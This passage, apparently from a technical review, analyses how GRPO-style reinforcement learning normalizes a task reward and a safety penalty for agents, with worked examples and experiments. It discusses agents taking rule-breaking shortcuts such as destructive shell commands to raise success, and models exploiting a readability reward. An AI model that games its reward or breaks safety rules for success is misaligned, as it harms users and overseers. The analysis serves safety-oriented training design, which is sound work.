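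Judges' scores vary by far more than 0.01 for reasons unrelated to content. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, took 60 travel plans written for groups of people and produced 55 versions of each, changing the wording or layout but not the plan itself. Three language-model judges scored them from 1 to 10. For plans of medium and high quality, the scores for versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.1 points, about a tenth of the scale. Weighing several travellers' wishes is probably harder than spotting a destructive command, so a safety judge's scores may vary less.

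They also calculate how often such noise reverses an advantage. For an attempt whose true score lies one standard deviation from the group's mean, the probability of the correct sign is

Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the noise. In a group of 16, the sign is right 85 percent of the time if true differences and noise are equally large. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true differences, the sign is right 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Mean-centring alone gets the sign wrong just as often, but its wrong advantages are as small as the differences that produced them.

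Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, analyse the effect on the gradient. With K attempts at a task, they show that the expected squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least

(1/K) · (noise variance / reward variance) · E‖∇ log π‖²

The bound rises as the rewards within a task become more alike, but only up to a limit. The reward variance includes the noise, so the ratio never exceeds 1, and the error levels off once noise accounts for all the differences between attempts.

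As with the penalty weight, dividing by the group's standard deviation causes harm only when training combines groups. If a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, mean-centring alone gives advantages of about ±0.5 in a group with eight real violations and about ±0.01 in a group with none. Division brings both to about ±1, so the model is trained on noise with advantages as large as those for real violations.

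Wang, Gui and colleagues tested how much an agent learns from tasks on which its attempts earn similar rewards. They sorted puzzles from Sokoban, a box-pushing game, into quarters by reward variance and trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each quarter. From the highest variance to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 percent. Small differences in reward carry little information under any algorithm, so these results do not yet show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards caused the lower success rates.

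Discarding low-variance puzzles raised peak success on Sokoban by 9.0 points under GRPO but lowered it by 0.4 under Dr. GRPO, which already gives such puzzles little weight. This would be expected if GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes them harmful. But PPO, which doesn't do this division, gained 16.0 points from the same filter, so there must also be another cause. Wang, Gui and colleagues point to the drift penalty and the bonus for varied output, which keep their full strength when the reward signal fades. High variance doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. On FrozenLake, a navigation game in which moves can slip at random, the filter's advantage almost disappeared once most of the movement was random.

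*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division when training with a learned reward model, which gives each answer a finely graded and somewhat noisy score. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 57.0 to 61.2 percent. With two variants of the reward, it rose by 3.2 and 8.7 points. On mathematics problems with exact 0/1 rewards, removing the division made little difference. This contrast fits the noise explanation, although removing the division also changes how much each prompt counts.

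Hu and colleagues tried the opposite with their phone agents: their rule shrinks the divisor further when a group's rewards are close together. Some of their test steps hide part of the screen or contradict the instruction, and the agent should then go back or stop. Success on those steps fell from 78.3 to 72.7 percent, which they attribute to amplified noise. The rule also gave less weight to groups with widely spread rewards, which may have contributed to the fall. Success rose to 80.2 percent when they instead kept the divisor well away from zero by adding two fixed rewards, 0 and 1, to every group's statistics.

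Dividing by each group's standard deviation doesn't always hurt training on graded rewards. In the recommender experiments in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on fractional rewards did better with this division than with a single divisor for the whole batch. Those fractions came from counts of real people's answers, so small differences between them were meaningful. To check whether small differences in a safety judge's scores are also meaningful, a designer can have the judge score reworded copies of the same attempt and compare the spread of those scores with the spread between different attempts in a group.

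## Normalizing reward and penalty separately

Joint normalization divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, σ_S, which depends on the task outcomes, the violations and λ together. Separate normalization gives each its own divisor. For every rollout in a group, compute

Z_R = (R − p) / σ_R and Z_C = (C − q) / σ_C

and combine the two afterwards:

A = Z_R − λZ_C

Z_R is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's task reward exceeds the group mean, and Z_C is the corresponding number for its safety cost. Z_R is zero for every rollout in the group if they all have the same reward, and Z_C is zero for every rollout if they all have the same cost.

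### Three reasons for one rule

Between September 2025 and February 2026, three papers proposed this rule, each to solve a different problem.

Ichihara and colleagues wanted to stop a reward with a large spread from taking over the sum, as readability did in their translation experiment. The advantage in their method, MO-GRPO, is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_K for K rewards, with no weights. They prove that the correlation between reward i and this advantage is

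(1 + the sum of its correlations with the other rewards) / √(K + the sum of all correlations between different rewards)

where the sum under the root counts each pair twice. The spreads of the rewards no longer appear. Two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the advantage, and two correlated rewards still have equal correlations with it. Take the group of eight in which four rollouts succeed and one of those four violates, and treat −C as the second reward. At λ = 1, joint normalization gives correlations of 0.77 for the task reward and 0.29 for the safety reward. MO-GRPO gives 0.56 for both.

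Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change how MO-GRPO ranks rollouts. They consider this an advantage because developers don't have to tune the scales of learned reward models. But if the designer writes a safety penalty as a reward of −λC, the normalization divides it by λσ_C and λ cancels out. For λ to have an effect, it has to multiply the normalized value Z_C instead of C.

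In GDPO, Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately and then apply the weights. Before a further step across the batch, the advantage is w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ, where each Z is a normalized reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a matching option, `normalize_then_sum`, in TRL, a software library for training language models. With that option, a penalty function that returns −0.5 for a violation works the same as one that returns −1, and only the separate list of reward weights can reduce the penalty's effect.

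Their reason for normalizing separately is that joint normalization loses distinctions. Take a group of two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Joint normalization gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case. Separate normalization with equal weights gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, which Liu and colleagues consider right because the better rollout has met two goals. (Their own figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because they divide by G − 1.)

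This example shows that joint normalization discards the size of the difference between rollouts. Mean-centring alone would keep it, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They object that it adds few distinct advantage values in larger groups, but a larger number of distinct values does not make the values more accurate. Separate normalization recovers the size only in part, because it registers how many rewards differ and not by how much. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, calculate how far a separately normalized advantage moves when one rollout's raw reward changes slightly:

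(w/σ) · (1 − 1/G − Z²/G)

When only one rollout in a group of eight violates, its Z² is 7 and the bracket is exactly zero. Making the violation slightly worse does not change that rollout's advantage, which matches the earlier finding that severity cancels in this case.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about lost distinctions to graded rewards for image captions. With the other rollouts held fixed, a jointly normalized advantage depends only on a rollout's total, so any two combinations of rewards with the same total get the same advantage. But the designer may have intended those combinations to be equal. At λ = 1, a violating success and a clean failure both score 0, so they are equally good by the designer's formula, and joint normalization gives them equal advantages. Separate normalization does so only if σ_R and σ_C are equal. Otherwise it favours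 one of them, and which one depends on the rest of the group. In a group of eight, the clean failure's advantage is higher by 1.02 when there are four successes and one violation, and the violating success's advantage is higher by 1.02 when there are one success and four violations.

In one example, Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages where joint normalization gives zero, but with equal weights both give zero. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and joint normalization gives zero advantages. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the separately normalized values are opposites and also cancel.

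Girgis and colleagues adjust λ during training, so they need a change in λ to have a predictable effect. Under joint normalization, raising λ also weakens the task reward. In the group of eight above, raising λ from 0.5 to 10 shrinks the gap in advantage between a clean success and a clean failure from 2.16 to 0.32. Under the rule A = Z_R − λZ_C, the gap is 2 at any λ. Their version of this rule, Constrained GRPO, also puts a weight on Z_R and makes all the weights add up to 1. Raising the weight on one penalty therefore lowers the other weights, but the weights don't affect the divisors used in normalization.

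### Where λ works again

When all attempts in a group earn the same task reward, the normalized reward Z_R is zero and the advantage is −λZ_C, where Z_C is the normalized penalty and λ is its weight. If all eight attempts in a group fail and one of them also violates a safety constraint, the violating attempt gets an advantage of −1.32 at λ = 0.5 and −0.13 at λ = 0.05. Each of the other seven gets +0.19 and +0.02, respectively. Normalizing reward and penalty jointly gave the violating attempt −2.65 at both weights.

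Under separate normalization, the normalized penalty for a violation is λ/σ_C in every group. It depends on how many rollouts violate, but not on how many succeed or whether the violator succeeded. In the batch described earlier, half of the 100 groups were all-fail groups with one violator, and half had four successes and one violating success. Cutting λ tenfold in that batch now reduces the sum of the normalized penalties from 151 to 15, the full 90 percent, compared with only 24 percent under joint normalization.

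Separate normalization therefore makes it less risky to keep same-outcome groups. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) used GDPO to train a model that judges the safety of agents' behaviour, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on three parts of the judgment, and kept every group in which at least one of the three rewards varied. Under joint normalization, keeping every such group would include some in which only a secondary term varies. That term would then have full strength whatever its weight, as the experiments with length penalties showed.

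Separate normalization also removes the jump that occurred when only violators succeed. In that case R equals C, so Z_R equals Z_C and

A = (1 − λ)Z_R

When a group of eight has four violating successes and four failures, separate normalization gives each violating success an advantage of +0.5 at λ = 0.5, +0.01 at λ = 0.99, zero at λ = 1 and −0.01 at λ = 1.01. Joint normalization gives +1 for every λ below 1 and −1 for every λ above it. Separate normalization is also less sensitive to small changes in the group. If one of the four failures becomes a clean success at λ = 0.99, the advantage of each violating success falls from +0.01 to −0.22, compared with a fall from +1 to −0.36 under joint normalization.

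### The exchange rate inside a group

These repairs change the trade between success and safety. Within a group, success adds 1/σ_R to a rollout's advantage and a violation subtracts λ/σ_C. One violation therefore cancels

λ · σ_R / σ_C

successes, where joint normalization and mean-centring would both have it cancel λ. Rewriting the rule makes the substitution visible:

A = (1/σ_R) · [ (R − p) − λ(σ_R/σ_C)(C − q) ]

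Normalizing reward and penalty separately is equivalent to taking the mean-centred score, replacing the penalty weight λ with λσ_R/σ_C, and dividing the result by σ_R. The designer never sees this new weight, which differs from group to group.

| Successes out of eight | Violations out of eight | Successes cancelled by one violation | The same at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.51λ | 0.76 |
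| 1 | 1 | λ | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.66λ | 0.33 |

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the rule to a safety cost in robot-control models and justifies it by saying that separate normalization preserves the relative structure of task reward and safety cost. Each does keep its order and relative spacing within a group, but the relation between the two changes.

The new rate can decide whether training reinforces a violation. In the group with four successes, one of them a violation, the violating success had an advantage of +0.13 at λ = 0.5. Under separate normalization its task part is +1 and its safety part is −0.5 × 2.65, so the total is −0.32. Clean successes get +1.19 and clean failures −0.81. Setting the violator's advantage to zero gives a new break-even weight:

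λ = √( (1 − p)q / (p(1 − q)) )

The next table again assumes one violation in eight, always in a successful rollout.

| Successes out of eight | Violator's advantage at λ = 0.5, joint | The same, separate | Break-even weight, joint | Break-even weight, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.90 | +0.41 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 4 | +0.13 | −0.32 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 6 | −0.44 | −0.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
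| 7 | −0.90 | −0.94 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Separate normalization is stricter in the middle rows because σ_R exceeds σ_C there. For the same reason, training starts to reinforce clean failures at a lower λ. With four successes and one violation, a clean failure's advantage becomes positive once λ exceeds 2.65, compared with 4 under joint normalization.

When scores are 0 or 1, group size limits how far the exchange rate between violations and successes can drift from λ. In a group of eight, σ_R and σ_C both lie between 0.33 and 0.5 whenever they are not zero, so one violation cancels between 0.66λ and 1.51λ successes. The range is 0.48λ to 2.07λ in a group of 16 and 0.25λ to 4.03λ in a group of 64. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about groups of four, where the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward has only two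 non-zero values, and conclude that the reweighting matters mainly for continuous rewards. There is no such limit for a graded safety judge, whose scores may barely differ. As σ_C shrinks towards zero, the task reward needed to offset one point of the judge's score grows without bound, though the normalized differences stay at their usual size.

Olaleye and colleagues also derive what training then improves. Treating the group statistics as constants, each task contributes p/σ_R − λq/σ_C in place of p − λq. In large groups σ_R is √(p(1 − p)) and σ_C is √(q(1 − q)), so the result of Thrampoulidis and colleagues for a single reward applies to each part, and training improves the average over tasks of

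2·arcsin(√p) − 2λ·arcsin(√q)

The square root makes rare violations count for much more than their frequency would suggest. In the earlier example, a shortcut raises the repair agent's success rate from 30 to 90 percent. The table gives the penalty weight above which this shortcut scores lower than a careful method that never commits a violation.

| How often the shortcut violates | Weight needed under p − λq | Weight needed under the arcsine objective |
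|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| One run in ten | 6 | 2.1 |
| One run in a thousand | 600 | 21 |

Under p − λq, both thresholds were 6, so any weight that deterred the one-in-ten shortcut also made doing nothing better than the honest attempt, which has 30 percent success and 5 percent accidental violations. Under the arcsine objective, the same attempt stays better than doing nothing until λ reaches 2.6, so a weight of 2.3 deters the shortcut without favoring inaction. The range of suitable weights is narrow, and the calculation assumes large groups. In a group of eight, the penalty for a lone violation never exceeds 3.02λ, however rare violations are.

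### Raw events or standardized signals

Whether λσ_R/σ_C is a distortion depends on what the designer wants λ to weight. Olaleye and colleagues state that mathematics alone does not determine which weighting is appropriate.

One argument against separate normalization starts from two premises: λ sets how many successes offset one deleted directory, and the harm of deleting it does not depend on what the other seven rollouts did. If both hold, the trade should be the same in every group, and separate normalization is wrong to let it vary. The premise about harm is hard to dispute. The premise about λ is weaker, because designers mostly choose their weights by trial, as Loye and colleagues did, rather than by estimating harm. It fails for scores without a natural unit. For example, nobody can say how much translation accuracy a tenth of a point of readability is worth before seeing how widely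 the two scores vary.

Standardizing reward and penalty separately lets the designer's weight set how much each signal influences the update. This is useful if the signals' units are arbitrary, because a weight on raw scores is then arbitrary too. But the unit of a 0/1 safety penalty is one violation, which is meaningful, and a small σ_C means that nearly all the rollouts in the group behaved alike. Standardizing turns that agreement into extra weight. A designer may well want to penalize rare violations more heavily, but the increase ought to come from a judgment about risk, and here it comes from p, q and the group size.

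Standardizing the task reward and the penalty separately also does not give them equal influence across a batch. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward's signal by the sum of its squared advantages. Under separate normalization, each group contributes the same amount if the reward varies within it and nothing otherwise, so the total is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. In the earlier batch, where the task outcome varied in 10 groups out of 100 and the safety cost varied in all of them, the penalty at λ = 0.5 supplies 2.5 times as much signal as the task reward. If violations occur at a rate of one in 1,000, the task reward supplies more, because only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 contain a violation.

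Each reward also has less influence as more are added. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the correlation between the task reward and the advantage falls from 0.71 with two uncorrelated rewards to 0.45 with five. The training log in *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes GDPO's failure with five rewards to this kind of dilution, and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. None of its four GDPO variants beat the existing method, but one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so normalization was not the only problem.

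Olaleye and colleagues take a third view, that each weight should apply to what remains of a reward after removing its correlation with the others. They argue that otherwise the variation two rewards share counts twice. With weights of 1 and 0.5, however, this method gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.8. If the second reward were for safety, and safe behaviour and success nearly always went together, the agent would earn more for violating a safety rule than for following it, given the same task outcome. In one of their mathematics runs, where two rewards were almost identical, this reversal drove the format reward down from 0.67 to 0.13.

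Girgis and colleagues have training adjust λ until violations fall to a target rate. They state that their rule does "not imply exact preservation of the original unnormalized Lagrangian objective", meaning the task reward minus the weighted costs in raw units. They adopt the rule to get a steadier learning signal. That defence is coherent when training adjusts λ, because changes in λ then need only affect violations reliably, and its value doesn't have to represent an amount of task success. The defence does not cover a designer who fixes λ at 0.5 and expects two violations to cancel one success.

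A common divisor doesn't offer an easy way out. Jiang and colleagues multiply each normalized signal by its own standard deviation again and divide the sum by the weighted total of those deviations. For one reward and one penalty, the result is

A = [ (R − p) − λ(C − q) ] / (σ_R + λσ_C)

Within a group, one violation again offsets exactly λ successes. But when every attempt fails, the reward spread σ_R is zero and the divisor is λσ_C, where σ_C is the penalty spread, so λ cancels out as it does in ordinary GRPO. Dividing by the signals' own spread has preserved either this exchange rate or the effect of λ in groups where every attempt has the same task outcome, but not both. Subtracting the group mean without dividing preserves both, but the updates then grow with λ.

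With 0/1 scores and groups of eight, separate normalization is the better option. It shifts the exchange rate between reward and penalty by a factor of at most 1.51 in either direction, whereas under joint normalization a tenfold change in λ can have no effect. In groups of 64, or with finely graded costs, the shift from separate normalization is large enough that a designer should calculate it before relying on a fixed λ.

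### Dividing again across the batch

Unlike MO-GRPO and Constrained GRPO, GDPO normalizes again after adding the weighted signals. It subtracts the mean of all the advantages in the batch and divides by their standard deviation, σ_B. Without this step, the advantages would grow as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues report that some runs without it failed to converge.

The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so with groups of equal size the batch mean is zero and only the division has an effect. *MemCalib* (2026) writes the step as division of every summed advantage by one number. This leaves all ratios in the batch unchanged, so one violation still cancels λσ_R/σ_C successes in its group, and the balance between groups stays the same.

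The value of σ_B itself depends on λ. Its square is the mean squared advantage, averaged over groups. That mean is λ² in a group where all rollouts have the same task outcome and some violate, and 1 in a group with mixed outcomes and no violations. If no group in the batch has mixed outcomes, every advantage and σ_B are proportional to λ, so λ cancels again. More generally, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that with a single objective and any positive weight, advantages normalized in this way are proportional to those of ordinary GRPO.

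In the following table, each group with mixed outcomes has four successes and no violations. Every other group has eight failures, one of which includes a violation.

| Groups with mixed outcomes, out of 100 | Violator's advantage at λ = 0.5 | Violator's advantage at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.67 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −2.61 | −1.18 |
| 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Cutting λ tenfold reduces the penalty about ninefold in a batch with 50 mixed groups, but only 2.2-fold in a batch with one. The ratio of penalty to reward still scales with λ in the second batch, because the advantage of a success in the mixed group rises from 1.97 to 8.95. Only that group's successes then offset the penalties in 99 groups.

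The cancellation can be worse than under joint normalization. If only 25 of 100 all-fail groups contain a violator, σ_B is λ/2 because the other 75 groups contribute zeros to the average. Each violator then gets −5.29 at any positive λ, twice what ordinary GRPO would give it. In general, the magnitude of a violator's advantage is multiplied by the square root of the ratio of all groups to groups in which the cost varies. A hard batch with very few violations therefore produces the largest penalties per violation.

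Leaving out the batch-wide step doesn't fully prevent this, because the optimizer often rescales updates too. Adam, a standard choice for training language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant barely changes the size of the update. If the penalty were the only source of gradients for long enough, λ would stop mattering even with mean-centring alone. But Adam's averages span many batches, so a batch of only failures still has less effect when λ is small, provided recent batches contained a task signal. GDPO's batch-wide step uses statistics from the current batch only.

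With plain gradient steps, multiplying every advantage by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate. *SocialRL* (2026) shows this for GRPO's divisor in the limit of large groups. The equivalence holds only for the part of the update that comes from advantages. GRPO keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference model separate from the advantage, so doubling every advantage halves the penalty's relative strength and lets the agent move further from that model.

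## Experiments with separately normalized rewards

Most experiments with separate normalization pair the main reward with one for readability, format or length. They test whether the method keeps one reward from outweighing another, which also matters for a safety penalty. But in few of them would breaking a safety rule help the model succeed. Li and Shi's experiments come closest to testing safety rules, but they change several other things besides the normalization.

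### Noisy rewards and readable translations

Ichihara and colleagues first tried MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a small network repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives three noisy rewards. None of the rewards represented safety, and their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five runs with groups of eight, MO-GRPO improved all three rewards and found good options sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

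The three rewards also do not conflict. Each option has a single underlying quality, and all three rewards rise with it, so they share the same best option. The only difficulty is noise. While the network still chooses at random, differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 2.9 to the summed reward, and noise contributes 9.1. Normalizing each reward separately gives the nearly noiseless reward as much weight as the noisiest one, which changes these figures to roughly 1.6 and 0.7. This improvement depends on the reward with the smallest spread also being the most reliable. If a safety judge's scores varied little and mostly at random, normalizing them separately would amplify the noise.

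In the English–Japanese translation experiment described earlier, accuracy and readability conflicted. Ichihara and colleagues ran it with three models of about 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives the results for Llama and for Sarashina, a Japanese model.

| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | Accuracy | Readability |
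|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 50.0% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama, GRPO | 35.6% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Sarashina, untrained | 50.0% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 66.0% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.69 | 0.76 |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy on both models, while MO-GRPO raised both scores. The win rates are harder to interpret because on Qwen, the third model, MO-GRPO won 88.8 percent of comparisons and Dr. GRPO won 69.6 percent, although their accuracy and readability scores were within 0.01 of each other. The judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measures.

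Penalizing output in the wrong language worked almost as well as changing the normalization. In a parallel experiment with Chinese, Llama's output was not in Chinese 68.7 percent of the time after GRPO and 5.6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large wrong-language penalty to the readability reward, the share after GRPO fell to 1.2 percent. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 percent.

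Fixed divisors also worked. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and used those values for every group. The model no longer exploited the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that each reward needs a reasonable scale, not normalization within each group. Fixed divisors are attractive for a safety penalty because they keep the weight of a violation relative to a success the same in every group. Ichihara and colleagues object that reward statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable. That is a smaller problem for a 0/1 safety cost, because a cost of 1 means one violation in any text.

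When two rewards conflict, training with equal weights can leave a model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to follow instructions with a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the first score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO ended at 5.28 and 0.42. They consider this the right outcome because both rewards matter, but training barely improved the first score and did not improve the second. They acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and leave the choice of weights to later work.

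### Tool calls in the right format

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO first on tool calling. The model earned a format reward of 1 if it put its reasoning, tool calls and reply between the right markers in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured how closely the calls matched a reference. Like a safety rule, the format rule governs how the model does the task, though it isn't about safety. Training ran for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

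| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest and shrinks with the larger model, from 4.3 to 0.6 percentage points on format. Dropping the division by the standard deviation solved the problem in the experiments on household tasks and answer length, but here it left the model with 0 percent on the format reward.

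The two findings may have a common cause. In the earlier experiments, the second reward was small and did harm once division by the standard deviation amplified it. The format reward is also small, since it can change the total by only 1, while correctness can change it by 6. But here the designers wanted the model to learn the small reward. Joint normalization amplifies the format reward whenever the rollouts in a group tie on correctness, whereas mean-centring alone leaves it small in every group. A safety penalty with a small λ would be affected in the same way.

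A weak reward alone does not explain why format compliance fell below the untrained model's 4.74 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training. They took their settings from a recipe written for ordinary GRPO, so a different learning rate might have changed the result.

### A length limit that ignores its weight

The mathematics experiments used a second reward with the same form as a 0/1 safety penalty. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens, so exceeding the limit lost as many points as answering incorrectly. Liu and colleagues trained three models with 16 rollouts per problem and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-length answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four.

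The largest difference was on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 percent and exceeded the limit 91.5 percent of the time. After GRPO, it scored 23.1 percent and exceeded the limit 10.8 percent of the time. After GDPO, it scored 29.4 percent and exceeded the limit 6.5 percent of the time. The correctness reward also began to fall after about 400 training steps with GRPO, while it kept rising with GDPO.

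At equal weights, joint and separate normalization give the same advantages in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. GDPO's benefit must therefore come from groups with mixed outcomes, apart from any effect of its extra division across the batch. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling, so it is uncertain whether the benefit is reliable. Li and Shi report that a 2.4-fold speed-up in one of their pilots reversed when they reran the identical configuration, which shows how misleading a single run can be.

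Liu and colleagues then reduced the weight on the length reward while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned version that gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers that were over the limit after training. Before training, the share was 85.6 percent.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
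|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight λ barely changed the model's behaviour under either algorithm. Under GRPO, this could be partly because λ cancels out in groups where every response has the same outcome. GDPO avoids this cancellation as long as correctness varies within other groups in the batch, but halving λ had just as little effect there.

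Liu and colleagues explain that keeping answers short is much easier to learn than getting them right. With equal weights, the smaller of the DeepSeek models earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps. Once every answer in a group is within the limit, they all receive the same length reward, so its weight has no effect. The weight therefore affects how fast the model learns the rule more than how well it eventually follows it. An agent that can do its job without destructive commands would probably respond the same way, ending with few violations at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Testing different weights in such a case therefore reveals little about how closely an algorithm follows the designer's trade-off.

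The conditioned reward did make the weight matter again. When all the answers in a group are wrong, every one of them earns zero for length, so the model no longer learns to give short wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO, both at a weight of 1. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.)

But separate normalization was not what restored control. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised GRPO's share of over-length responses in fairly even steps. GDPO's share jumped from 12.3 to 31.9 percent at the first reduction and then barely changed. At every weight, though, GDPO had a lower over-length share than GRPO and higher average accuracy.

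A conditioned reward also suits a length limit better than a safety rule. For the repair agent, the reward would be R + λR(1 − C), which adds a bonus for clean work only if the hidden test passes. As with a gated reward, a failed attempt would receive the same reward whether or not the agent deleted a directory. The lack of a penalty is harmless for answer length, because a long wrong answer only wastes computing time.

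The conditioned version also does less to discourage violations that lead to success. In the earlier example, a shortcut that always violates raises success from 30 to 90 percent. With a subtracted penalty, the careful method scores higher than the shortcut once λ exceeds 0.6. With the conditioned bonus, the careful method averages 0.3(1 + λ) and the shortcut 0.9, so λ has to exceed 2.

### Three rewards at once

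For programming problems, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, meeting a conditioned length limit and, in some runs, code that ran without errors, which concerns defects rather than harms. With the first two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With the third reward added, that difference nearly disappeared, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer over-length answers than GRPO. GDPO's pass rate on Codeforces was 71.2 percent with two rewards and 69.4 percent with three. This drop fits the earlier calculation that each reward's influence shrinks as designers add more, though these are again single comparisons.

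Separate normalization alone does not always stop same-outcome groups from making training collapse. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, with rewards for correct answers and for speed, but none for safety. Replacing separate normalization with joint normalization made training noisier and slower and lowered the peak reward. But even with separate normalization, training eventually collapsed unless a filter removed groups in which every answer was wrong or all answers were about equally fast. Trouble in the all-wrong groups is expected from the algebra, because a second reward with a weight of 1 keeps its full strength there under either method.

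### Penalizing actions that break a rule

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a second channel that scores individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty of λ on its tokens, and an action that fulfils an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it, earns a credit of β. Li and Shi normalize the two channels separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't overwhelm the rarer action signals. They don't give the normalization formula or the values of λ and β, so the weight of a violation relative to a success in their experiments is unknown.

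On TerminalBench, the rules covered destructive shell commands such as `rm -rf` or dropping a database, so the second signal there was a safety penalty. The table compares the methods over five runs each, all using a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Per attempt | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
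| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80 percent, and every run with the penalty had fewer violations than every run without it. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop did not come from doing less. The effect on task success is unclear because both methods solved roughly one task in ten, and Li and Shi acknowledge that a small loss would not be detectable at that rate.

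Li and Shi's simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks fill part of this gap. The rules required the agent to verify a precondition before acting, to read before changing anything, and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the full method, success stayed high and nearly all attempts were free of violations, for models between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. However, the agent could succeed at these tasks with or without following the rules. An agent that can succeed while following the rules will eventually do so at any positive λ, so these experiments, like the length limit, do not test the trade-off λ is supposed to set.

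### The inaction trap in practice

Li and Shi also studied training without the outcome reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a proof language whose checker accepts or rejects each step, and compared five training signals with three runs each. The penalty in this test was for steps that caused errors, not harm.

| Training signal | Result in three runs |
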